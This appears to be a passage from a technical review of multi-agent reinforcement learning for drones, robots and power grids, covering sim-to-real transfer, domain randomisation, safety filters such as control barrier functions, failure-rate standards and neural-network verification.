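With the full method, the team's success rate was about five percentage points lower on hardware than in simulation, a difference that could be chance with only 60 physical runs. But the change varied widely by starting arrangement. Success fell from 84% to 50% from one arrangement and rose from 79% to 100% from another. The physical robots also took about 15% longer to score. Some runs failed because a robot's vision software did not detect the defender, a fault that no change to the learned policy would have fixed.

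In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) measured an even smaller loss at much higher speeds. Up to four drones raced around a 75-metre circuit at up to 22 metres per second. With four drones, the average drone covered about 90% of the race before finishing or crashing, both in simulation and on hardware. With two or three, every physical drone finished. The drones competed rather than sharing a team reward, and the hardware results come from only three races for each number of drones. A motion-capture system tracked every drone's position, which removed most of the sensor errors that an outdoor swarm would face.

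Losses can be much larger. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested single robot arms on matched simulated and real tasks, and every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could easily knock it out of place. The policies ranked in largely the same order on hardware, even though their success rates were lower. A simulator may therefore be good enough for choosing between two controllers but not for estimating how often either will fail.

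An agent can also depend on its simulated partners. Geles and colleagues trained some groups of four drones together throughout. The drones in each group learned to take different lines around the track and almost never collided. When copies of one drone raced each other instead, they covered only about 60% of the race. Drones that had trained against a varied pool of opponents covered about 90%, but only 56% when eight raced at once. A grid operator who replaces one agent in a trained team, or updates only its software, could see a similar drop in performance.

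### What robot simulators leave out

Most simulators leave out *delay* and assume that an action takes effect at once, according to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025). Suppose a drone is 1 metre to the right of its target, and its policy always orders a move that cancels the error it observes. Without delay, the drone is on target after one step. If every order takes effect one step late, the drone's position is 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and so on, swinging from side to side forever. With the same delay, a policy that corrected only half of the error each time would settle on the target.

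In *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, Mednikov and Gal (2026) found this kind of over-correction in swarms of 3 to 18 drones. Their fast simulator treated each drone as a point and left out the time a real aircraft needs to tilt before it moves sideways. They flew one drone at a time in a detailed simulator, learned a correction for the difference between the two simulators, and added it to the fast one. Policies trained with the correction did better than those trained without it in all 24 combinations of task and team size. Every test took place in simulation, so the method has not been tested against the detailed simulator's own errors.

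Contact is hard to model because small differences in angle or friction can send an object in a different direction. In Labiosa and Hanna's training simulator, a ball rolled away from a robot at a fixed speed and predictable direction. Without added randomness, the robots learned to push the ball steadily into the goal and hardly ever kicked it. This worked in the simulator, but the ball rolled less predictably with the physical robots, and success fell to 28%.

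A drone pushes air downwards, and this downwash can destabilise another drone flying close below it. Kiran, Ayanian and Breuer (2025), in *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems*, measured the forces and the wake from one and two drones. They note that operators usually avoid the problem by keeping drones well apart, which limits how tightly a swarm can fly. Geles and colleagues included a model of downwash in their training simulator. Mednikov and Gal calculated their correction from drones that flew alone, so it cannot include downwash. A simulator that is accurate for each agent alone can therefore still mispredict how the team behaves.

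Battery voltage drops as a drone flies, so the same motor command produces less thrust. Without correction, a hovering drone whose thrust falls 10% below what it needs accelerates downwards at about 1 metre per second squared and loses half a metre in the first second. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025), a small onboard controller corrected the racing drones' rotation but not their thrust, so the policy had to detect the loss of height and compensate.

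### Randomising the simulator

Developers seldom know the exact mass, delay or battery voltage that a policy will meet. Domain randomisation deals with this by changing the simulator's settings from one training episode to the next. If ξ stands for these settings, training looks for the policy with the highest

E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

which is the average reward over the whole range of settings. The policy cannot do well by fitting one exact value, so it has to rely more on feedback from its sensors.

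Randomising one setting in a simulator can prepare a controller for variation in a different one in reality. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) varies the strength of gravity to prepare a drone for errors in thrust caused by battery voltage or a wrong mass. This works because a hovering drone starts to sink at the same rate whether gravity is 10% stronger or thrust is 10% weaker, and the policy learns to respond with more thrust.

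Flights with real drones show that a controller needs some randomisation in training, but that too much makes it fly worse. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), single drones flew a race course three times, the first time with a full battery and the last with a nearly empty one. Policies trained with 10% randomisation earned the highest rewards. Those trained with 30% did worse, and with no randomisation the drone missed the gates. The gap between simulated and real results was smaller at 30% than at 10%, even though the 10% policies flew better.

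*How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a small drone. Too little randomisation made the drone hold its height less accurately, and too much significantly degraded control. The paper recommends varying the mass, inertia and motor strength by 10% to 20% in either direction.

A wide range increases the policy's error. Suppose the ideal thrust setting varies evenly by up to w on either side of 1, and the policy has no information about which value applies. A setting of 1 then minimizes the average squared error, which is w²/3. That is 0.0033 when w is 10% and 0.03 when w is 30%, nine times as much. A policy that can estimate the true value from recent measurements avoids much of this error, but it needs time to make the estimate.

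Randomising the wrong thing can also do harm. Labiosa and Hanna's robots needed random ball movement, but adding random errors to their observations during training reduced their success in the detailed simulator from 88% to 52%. Labiosa and Hanna think the robots' software already located the ball well enough, so the extra noise only made the task harder to learn. Making the training simulator more realistic did not always help either. A real kick takes about a second, but when the simulator included this delay, the robots had difficulty learning to kick and pushed the ball instead.

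Competition between agents may add useful variety. Pasumarti and colleagues used the same simulator and randomisation to train some drones to beat an opponent and others to follow the course quickly alone. The drones trained against an opponent transferred to hardware more reliably. The two methods used different rewards, so the opponent may not explain the whole difference.

Randomisation varies only what the simulator already contains. Changing a drone's mass by 20% does not prepare its controller for downwash if the simulator does not model downwash. The 2026 grid competition had the same limitation. It randomised the timing and targets of attacks, but attacks were cancelled whenever a line was already open, so the controller could rely on that rule in every scenario. To prevent this, the organisers would have to change the rule, for example by letting the opponent strike a second line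 when one is already out. Krame Kadurha and colleagues propose going further, with attackers that adapt their timing and targets to cause the longest interruptions or the highest costs.

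## Can a safety layer guarantee what training cannot?

A policy that scores well in simulation may still act dangerously when the real system differs from the simulator. One remedy is to stop relying on the policy for safety. The learned policy proposes an action ã, and a separate, simpler mechanism decides what the system carries out:

a = S(s, ã)

Here s is the measured state and S is a fixed rule that engineers can inspect. If S blocks or corrects every harmful action, nobody needs to know exactly what the neural network has learned. Protection relays on power grids already work in a similar way, tripping an overloaded line whatever the dispatcher has ordered.

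### Simulating an action before carrying it out

The most direct safety layer tries each action in a simulator first. Malik (2026) built one for a single learned controller in Grid2Op, described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. It works in four steps:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line.
2. The safety layer simulates the grid one step ahead with that action.
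3. If any line would carry more than 98% of its limit, the layer blocks the action.
4. The controller does nothing instead.

The paper also describes a search for a similar but safe action in step 4, but its implementation notes mention only doing nothing.

Malik claims that safety under this design does not depend on the policy's quality. The experiments test that claim fairly well. Episodes could last up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours. A loading of 1 means a line is at its limit. The "two-level" policy picks broad switching goals and leaves the details to a lower level.

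| Test | Controller | Episodes | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, normal | Policy alone | 30 | 164.3 | 0.92 | None |
| 14 buses, normal | Policy with check | 30 | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not given |
| 14 buses, normal | Random actions with check | 30 | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not given |
| 14 buses, line outage | Policy alone | 20 | 50.4 | 1.21 | None |
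| 14 buses, line outage | Policy with check | 20 | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14 buses, line outage | Two-level policy with check | 20 | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Unseen grid | Two-level policy with check | 20 | 190.2 | 0.84 | 0.1 |
| Unseen grid, 118 buses | Policy alone | 5 | 200.0 | 0.88 | None |
| Unseen grid, 118 buses | Policy with check | 5 | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Unseen grid, 118 buses | Two-level policy with check | 5 | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

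(The paper gives no separate episode count for the 118-bus grid, so the table uses its default of five.)

Under normal conditions, the check added about two hours to the average episode. But the 30 episodes with the check together fell 372 steps short of the maximum, so at least two of them ended early. A policy that chose random actions lasted only 102 steps with the check. If the check guaranteed safety whatever the policy did, the random policy should have lasted about as long as the trained one.

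After a line outage, the check tripled survival, but the peak loading still averaged 14% above the limit. The check can only veto actions, and if the outage itself has overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded. The two-level policy did much better with the same kind of check and hardly ever triggered it, so most of the improvement came from better proposals. On the 118-bus grid, the policy survived all 200 steps even without the check, so that test was too easy to show whether the check helps.

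The check also depends on its measurements and its model. Suppose a line can carry 100 megawatts and is carrying 105, but its meter reads 10% low. The meter shows 94.5, so an action that leaves the flow unchanged passes the check. An out-of-date record of which lines are in service, like the one in the 2026 L2RPN competition, can also make the simulation inaccurate.

A safety check that looks only one step ahead can also approve an action that overloads lines later. Suppose three lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, supply a town that needs 190 megawatts at 5 p.m. and 210 an hour later. At 5 p.m., the policy proposes disconnecting one line. Five minutes ahead, the other two would carry about 95 megawatts each, so the check approves the action. By 6 p.m. they carry 105 each, which is over their limit. According to the implementation notes, Malik's controller could disconnect lines but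 not reconnect them, so it could not have reversed the decision. Malik suggests that future work check several steps ahead.

### Agents that validate and undo their plans

Some grid agents built on language models use a similar check on whole plans. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one agent uses a power-flow calculation to confirm that a proposed command is valid and will not make the simulation break down, then runs the plan on a simulated copy of the network. A second agent checks whether the plan removed the original violations without causing new ones. If the plan did not help, the software restores the copy to its earlier state.

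Software can easily restore a simulated network because it has stored every value. On a real grid, an operator can close a line again but cannot undo a cascade that began when the line opened. Rollback therefore protects the grid only if it happens before any command leaves the simulator, and the validation is only as reliable as the simulator's model of the grid.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares such systems by whether they have an explicit verification step that fails safely. It rates the step in *Grid-Agent* as "partial" and those in GridMind and X-GridAgent as "implicit". A wider survey by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, finds limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring in all four fields it covers, which include power systems and robotics. These agents divide a task between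 them but did not learn together from a shared reward, so they provide little evidence of how a MARL team would behave behind the same checks.

### Control barrier functions

Robots move continuously, and a check that only asks whether they are about to collide may come too late for them to stop. A control barrier function limits how fast a system may approach danger. Engineers choose a function h of the state x that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. The safety layer then requires

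ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

where u is the action, ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the limit, it may hardly fall at all.

Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LEARN*, set out the usual way to apply this to a learned policy. At every step, the filter finds the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the inequality:

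minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

Suppose two robots drive straight towards each other. They are 3 metres apart and must stay at least 1 metre apart, so h = 3 − 1 = 2. Each policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second. The gap would shrink at 2 metres per second, so ḣ = −2. With α = 0.5, the left side of the inequality is −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1, which is below the required minimum of 0. The filter slows each robot to 0.5 metres per second, which raises the left side to 0. When the gap has shrunk to 2 metres, h is 1 and the filter limits each robot to 0.25 metres per second. The robots keep slowing down and never reach the 1-metre limit.

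This works only if the filter recalculates often enough. If it updated once every 3 seconds, both robots would continue at 0.5 metres per second after the first calculation and collide just as the next one was due. Chiu and colleagues point out that running a filter frequently enough to avoid collisions is a burden on small drones with weak processors.

The example also assumes that the robots can change speed instantly. Real drones need time to brake, so Chiu and colleagues use a barrier that takes account of acceleration. In slightly simpler notation, it is

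h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)) − c

where a₁ and a₂ are the strongest accelerations the two drones can manage, d is the distance between them, D is the minimum distance and c is the speed at which they are closing. The square root is the highest closing speed from which they can still stop in time. If each drone can brake at 2 metres per second squared, they are 5 metres apart and D is 1 metre, that speed is about 5.7 metres per second. Closing at 5 is still safe.

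Suppose a damaged motor halves one drone's braking. The highest safe speed drops to 4.9 metres per second, so 5 is too fast, but a filter that still assumes full braking will allow it. The guarantee holds only while the drone behaves as the filter's equations describe, and actuator faults change that behaviour.

Chiu and colleagues used their barrier only during training, as part of the reward. Their policy flew six small drones at up to 2 metres per second with all computing on board. Training with the barrier may have made the policy more cautious, but nothing on the drones would have blocked a bad action.

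### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s, replaces the whole controller when the system is at risk of becoming unsafe. It combines a high-performance controller, which can be a learned policy, with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor switches between them, and it must select the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system, which may be well before the system reaches a limit.

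On a distribution feeder, the simple controller could be droop control. The upper voltage limit is 1.05. Suppose that before droop control takes effect, the learned policy could raise the voltage by another 0.01 and a break in the clouds could add 0.005. The monitor therefore has to switch to droop control at 1.035. It should return control to the policy only at a clearly lower voltage, such as 1.02, or the feeder could alternate between the two controllers every few minutes.

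Here the guarantee depends on the monitor and the simple controller. Engineers must calculate which states droop control can recover from, and recalculate if the feeder's wiring changes. Chiu and colleagues describe a variant from earlier research in which a neural network classifies the state as safe or unsafe, and a backup policy takes over if it is unsafe. This avoids the calculation, but the protection then depends on another network that may be wrong.

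A time limit can also trigger the switch to a safety system. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), language-model agents propose ways to return a faulty industrial plant to a valid state and test them in a simulator. If the agents find no safe plan in the time allowed, the plant's ordinary safety system takes control.

The fallback must also work when every agent in a team switches to it at once. Droop settings that suit two inverters may over-correct when all six use them, and human operators acting as a fallback can be overwhelmed, as Waymo's were in San Francisco.

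### Actions that are safe alone but not together

Every agent's safety check can pass even though their joint action causes a failure. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, supply a town that needs 80. A different agent controls each line, and both agents propose disconnecting their lines at the same time. Each agent's check assumes the other line will stay in service and predicts that it will carry 80 megawatts, which is within its limit. Both checks pass, so both lines are disconnected and the town loses power.

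A central check could simulate the two actions together and block one. However, it needs every agent's proposal before any of them can act, and if it breaks down, the whole team loses either its protection or its ability to act. It may also be too slow. In the experiments in *GCBF+* (2024), a central barrier filter exceeded the available computing power with more than 32 simulated robots, while a learned policy that each robot ran for itself could handle 1,024.

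Barrier functions for pairs of robots have a similar gap. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of three air taxis, which cannot stop in mid-air and turn only slowly. Each pair was in a position from which the two aircraft could avoid each other, but the three still came closer than the permitted distance, because avoiding one neighbour can mean turning towards another. Control engineers call such a position a "leaky corner". Finding all of them for a large team is computationally infeasible.

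Choi and colleagues therefore train the policy to avoid these situations. Training penalizes an aircraft when more than one other aircraft is approaching it within a set conflict range. If a conflict arises anyway, a filter deals with the most urgent pair. They trained simulated drones in teams of four and tested them in teams of eight, over 25 episodes. Drones were too close together in 9.1% of the recorded data with DG-PPO, a method that learns its own barrier, in 8.8% with a hand-written barrier, and in none with the new method.

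The air-taxi results were less clear. When eight aircraft merged into one corridor, aircraft were too close in 0.055% of the data under a policy trained without regard to safety and in 0.021% under the new method. Where two corridors crossed, the shares were nearly equal, at 0.056% and 0.058%. The method's guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft flying at the same height.

A filter can also slow down a policy that was trained without it. Choi and colleagues flew three real drones through two shared waypoints. The drones finished in 13 seconds with a policy trained alongside the filter, but took 25 seconds with a policy trained without it. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint while others were passing, and the drone had to come back for a second attempt.

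### Sharing the work of avoidance

Two robots that must avoid each other need a rule for how much each one moves. The simplest rule splits the motion equally, but it can fail when a robot has neighbours on both sides. Suppose robot A stands between B and C, and both gaps are slightly too small and must widen at 0.4 metres per second. Under the equal rule, A would have to move away from both B and C at 0.2 metres per second, which is impossible. The gaps can still widen fast enough if A stands still and B and C each move away from it at 0.4 metres per second.

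In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) calculate the shares of responsibility that give the most hard-pressed robot the largest possible margin. They simulated 6 to 12 robots with different strengths in a square about 5 metres wide. Each robot could accelerate only in the direction it was facing.

With equal shares, 51% of steps left at least one robot with no action that satisfied its constraints, and robots came closer than the minimum distance in 118 of 160 runs. The calculated shares reduced these figures to 6.2% of steps and 24 runs (15%). Even a fully central filter had no solution in 5.6% of steps, so better sharing could not have removed the problem entirely.

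The calculation uses the positions and speeds of all the robots, so it again requires a central computer. If that computer or its radio link failed, the robots could return to equal shares, but the equal-shares rule failed about half the time in these tests.

Deadlock is another difficulty. The two robots in the earlier example never collide, but they end up facing each other about 1 metre apart, and neither reaches its goal. A barrier limits which actions robots can take but doesn't direct them around each other. Sah and Keshavan leave deadlock out of their study. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) uses a simple remedy in a simulated swarm, where a drone stuck for more than six steps moves sideways for a while.

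The choice of α also affects deadlock. In *GCBF+*, hand-written barriers with α = 0.1 were about as safe as learned ones, but many robots never reached their goals. With α = 1, the robots approached each other faster and sometimes could not brake hard enough.

### Learned barriers for large teams

A neural network can learn a barrier from simulated near misses, so engineers don't have to write one for every kind of robot. In *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a barrier and a policy together on eight simulated robots of four types. Each robot receives a description of how quickly its neighbours can change their movement in each direction, because a robot that can move sideways has more ways to avoid a collision than one that steers like a car.

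In tests with 128 robots and no obstacles, 98.9% of the robots kept the minimum distance throughout the run, and 95.2% also reached their goals. An average of 1.4 robots per run therefore came too close to another, in runs of at most 90 seconds. The minimum distance includes a margin around some types of robot, so not every breach would have been a physical collision. With 32 robots and 32 obstacles, 95.3% kept their distance and 82.3% also reached their goals.

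The policy was less safe for some types of robot that were not included in training. When Kim and colleagues left the car-like type out of training, an average of 86.1% of robots stayed safe, compared with 97.7% when training included all the types. They also ran the policy on five real robots in a space less than 4 metres wide. In the run they illustrate, one robot could only drive forwards, a restriction that no robot in training had. The robots avoided collisions under this policy but collided under two other methods. Kim and colleagues do not report a collision rate for the real robots.

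Kim and colleagues prove that a team stays safe if the learned barrier is positive only in safe states and the actions always satisfy the inequality. Training is meant to achieve both conditions but does not ensure either. The method is a form of safer training rather than a safety layer, because the optimisation that enforces the inequality runs only during training and the policy acts without a filter in operation.

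Horaira's swarm uses a separate safety layer that is not learned. Each drone may move only within its own side of the midline between itself and each neighbour, minus a buffer. Suppose two drones are 4 metres apart, each has a radius of 0.3 metres, and noise can push each up to 0.2 metres off course. The midline is 2 metres from each drone and the buffer is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 metres, so each may move up to 1.5 metres towards the other. Even if noise then pushes them closer together, their centres stay at least 0.6 metres apart, so their bodies do not overlap.

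Drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 simulated runs. Horaira proves that they cannot collide as long as each has a permitted place to go, and the five failures happened when jams or strong noise broke that condition. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with Kim and colleagues' robots, but this filter's failures are much easier to explain because the condition is explicit in the proof, and a monitor could check it during flight.

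### Controllers that are stable by construction

Engineers can also build a guarantee into the policy itself by restricting the neural network's form so that it cannot represent certain dangerous rules. Yuan and colleagues did this for the 13 solar inverters on the San Diego campus grid. Their design guarantees stability, meaning that the voltages settle instead of swinging further and further.

At each iteration, inverter i moves part of the way from its present reactive power qᵢ to a target φᵢ, which its network calculates from the voltages it receives:

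qᵢ(t + 1) = qᵢ(t) + ε(φᵢ(v(t)) − qᵢ(t))

The step size, ε, can determine whether the voltage settles. Suppose a single inverter faces a voltage of 1.03, and its target would shift the voltage by twice the deviation from 1.0, in the opposite direction. If the inverter moves all the way to its target at each step (ε = 1), the voltage runs 1.03, 0.97, 1.09, 0.85, with growing swings. If it moves a tenth of the way (ε = 0.1), the voltage runs 1.030, 1.024, 1.020, 1.017 and eventually settles at 1.010.

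For a whole network, Yuan and colleagues prove stability under two conditions. For any two sets of voltages v and v′, the targets must satisfy

Σᵢ (φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v′))(vᵢ − v′ᵢ) ≤ 0

and the step must be small enough:

ε < min{1, 2 / (1 + L²‖X‖²)}

The first condition means that when voltages rise, the inverters as a group must inject less reactive power or absorb more. One inverter may respond the opposite way if the others compensate. In the second condition, L is how sharply the targets can change with the voltages, and ‖X‖ is how strongly reactive power affects the voltages. In the one-inverter example, L‖X‖ is 2, so ε must be below 0.4.

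The network's design ensures the first condition, so it doesn't have to be tested after training. Each target is the negative slope of a convex function, a bowl-shaped curve whose slope never decreases. For example, the function k(v − 1)²/2 gives the target −k(v − 1), which is ordinary droop control. The learned controllers use more complicated convex functions that can depend on several voltages at once.

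On the daily cost measure used in the noise tests, the best learned version scored 0.70, about 53% higher than optimal power flow's 0.46. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the stability condition and partly to missing information, because the inverters receive no readings from buses without a controller.

The proof assumes that the network branches without forming loops, that its three phases carry equal loads, and that active power stays constant while the voltages settle. It also uses a simplified, linear version of the power-flow equations. For the full equations, it guarantees only that the voltages recover after a small enough disturbance, and Yuan and colleagues have not yet worked out how small. Their simulations used the full equations.

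A stable voltage can still be too high. If the inverters have no reactive power left, the voltage may settle at 1.07, and the proof does not rule this out. An operator would still need a limit on the voltage itself and a way to enforce it, such as cutting solar output.

A failed inverter can also undermine the guarantee. If the inverters do not communicate, each one meets the first condition by itself, so the others still meet it when one gets stuck. If they share readings, the stuck inverter may have been compensating for another whose response would not meet the condition by itself, and the proof no longer covers the remaining inverters. The version with full communication performed best when all the inverters worked, but its guarantee is more vulnerable to a failure.

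## How much testing or proof would be enough?

The guarantees of safety layers and stable designs depend on conditions that may not hold in operation, such as accurate meters and working inverters. An operator therefore needs to know how often the whole system, including its protections, would fail dangerously, and what evidence would show that this rate is low enough.

### Tolerable failure rates

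IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that run continuously or must act more than once a year, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures. According to a table published by the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level cuts the limit by a factor of ten.

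These limits apply to a complete safety function, which PR electronics describes as typically a sensor, a logic unit that decides and a final element that acts. On a feeder, these could be a voltage meter, a policy and an inverter. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that the sum of all the parts' failure rates must stay within the limit. If the meter contributes four dangerous failures per million hours and the inverter three, the policy can contribute only three in a SIL 1 function.

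For protection that has to act less than once a year, the standard instead limits the share of demands on which the protection fails. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* derives this share from how often the protection has to act and how many accidents are tolerable. If a backup has to act once every two years and the operator tolerates one accident in 1,000 years, the backup may fail once in 500 demands, which is SIL 2. A safety layer around a poor policy would act too often for this limit to apply. After a line outage, Malik's layer blocked an average of 23.6 actions per episode, and each episode lasted at most 17 hours.

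Hourly failure rates suit hardware that breaks down at random. A trained policy normally gives the same output for the same input, so its failure rate depends on how often dangerous inputs occur. The same policy could be safe on one feeder and dangerous on another, or safe only in summer.

### How many hours without a failure?

Suppose a controller has a probability p of failing dangerously in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the test ends without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

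(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, if each hour counts as a trial.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
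| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years |

A controller that only just meets the target of one failure per 100,000 hours will probably fail this test, because it has a 5% chance of running for 300,000 hours without a failure. A controller ten times safer has a 74% chance. A test that allows one failure has to run for about 474,000 hours to support the same claim.

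Simulated hours are much easier to obtain. The 300,000 hours amount to 1,786 simulated weeks, which ordinary computers can run. A perfect score on the 208 weeks of the 2026 L2RPN final (34,944 hours) would show only that the rate is below about 8.6 failures per 100,000 hours. That bound would apply only to the simulated conditions, and running the simulator longer would not correct its errors.

### Copies and retraining

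A hundred copies of a controller, each running on its own feeder for 3,000 hours (about four months), would together collect 300,000 hours. Those hours can be added together only if the copies fail independently. If a regional storm or a software fault would make them all fail at once, the test covers only 3,000 hours of exposure to such an event. By the rule of three, the operator could then rule out only a rate above one in 1,000 hours, or nearly nine events a year, each of which might affect all hundred feeders. A four-month test might also miss winter.

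Retraining restarts the count because it changes how the policy responds to its inputs. Suppose an operator retrains the inverters' policies every three months to keep up with new solar panels. Each version runs for about 2,190 hours, so the operator would need 137 independent copies to reach 300,000 hours before the next retraining. Experience with earlier versions is still useful evidence about the training method, but under the rule of three, the operator cannot add those hours to the new version's total.

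### Testing rare events

Testers can save time by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. This is called importance sampling. Each result for a condition u receives the weight

w(u) = p(u) / q(u)

where p(u) is how often the condition occurs in reality and q(u) is how often it occurs in the test.

Suppose a severe storm hits a hypothetical grid on one day in 10,000, and the controller fails in 2% of these storms. Storms then cause two failures per million days, so an ordinary simulation would run for an average of 500,000 days before the first one. If a tester instead simulates 2,000 days, half of them with storms, the controller fails about 20 times. The tester weights each failure by the real storm frequency divided by the simulated one, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 20 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or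 two per million days, the same as the true rate.

The estimate scales with the assumed frequency of storms, so if storms hit five times as often as assumed, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. The test also provides little evidence about calm weather. After 1,000 calm days without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% per day on the failure rate, which is 1,500 times the contribution from storms. Importance sampling therefore reduces the amount of testing needed only for hazards that the tester already knows about.

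Another method, called splitting, divides the path to a failure into stages. Suppose one run in 100 loads a line above 90%, one in 100 of those goes on to overload it, and one in 100 of those ends in a blackout. The probability of a blackout is then one in a million. The tester saves the simulated grid each time it reaches a new stage and starts many fresh runs from there, so a few thousand runs per stage are enough to estimate this probability. This assumes that blackouts develop through these stages, but a software fault that opened several lines at once would skip them.

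Testers can also search directly for inputs that make the controller fail. This is a good way to find faults, but it does not measure a failure rate, because the search may find a combination of readings that would never occur in service, or miss a common one because of where it started.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists rare events over long periods among the field's open problems. According to the survey, methods that look for the worst case either miss these events or greatly overestimate the danger.

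### Proving something about a neural network

Formal verification covers a whole range of inputs instead of a sample. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs Y, the verifier determines whether any input in X leads to an output in Y. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. X contains every sensor reading within a stated error of the true one, and the unsafe output is the command to drive forward.

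A tiny network shows how a proof works. Let x be how far the voltage is above its set point, in hundredths of the nominal voltage, and suppose the policy tells an inverter to absorb

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

megavars of reactive power. The operator wants a proof that f never exceeds 1.6 when x is between 0 and 2. Over that range, the first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the simplest upper bound on f is 2. This is too high to prove anything, because it combines the largest value of one term with the smallest value of the other, and no single voltage produces both.

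The verifier then splits the range into quarters and bounds each one separately. The upper bounds are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, all below 1.6, so the proof is complete. (The true maximum is 1.)

With one input, this took four pieces. Splitting each of five inputs into quarters gives 1,024 pieces, and splitting each of 20 gives about a trillion. Practical tools avoid most of this splitting by using better bounds and splitting only where necessary, but the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network.

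*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading tool of this kind. The tool first searches for an input that breaks the requirement. If it finds none, it calculates sloping upper and lower limits for every step of the network, then splits any undecided range into smaller pieces. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once. If time runs out, the result is "unknown", which is neither a proof of safety nor evidence of danger.

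Verification tools compete every year on a common set of problems, which gives an idea of the sizes involved. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list these examples:

| Problem | Parameters in the network | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
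| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |

The organisers set these sizes, and the tools did not necessarily solve every case. The largest network is less impressive than it looks, because some of its tests change only a single pixel. The control problems use far smaller networks because the proof has to cover a wide range of physical states. A verifier can also contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

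Power-system researchers face the same limits. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) notes that exact methods give firm guarantees on the worst violation of a grid's limits but scale too poorly for realistic models. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses formal proof for small grids and sampling for medium-sized ones. It argues that if enough grids of both sizes pass, a guarantee for the medium-sized ones is "almost assured". That expectation may be reasonable, but it is not a proof, because sampling can miss a small region of dangerous states.

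### When the physical system closes the loop

A proof about a single decision does not show that a series of decisions is safe, because an inverter might stay within its limits at every step while the voltage swings further and further. To rule this out, the verifier needs a model of the grid as well as the neural network.

One approach is to calculate every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. The calculated range has to include every reachable state, so it is usually too wide, and the excess builds up. If each three-minute step makes the range 10% wider than necessary, after an hour it is almost seven times as wide as necessary, and the verifier may report an overvoltage that could never happen.

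Li, Zhong and colleagues also describe a way to avoid following the system step by step. Engineers choose a function V that is zero at the desired state and grows with distance from it, and a boundary ρ that V must not exceed. The verifier then checks that every state inside the boundary satisfies

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(present state) + d

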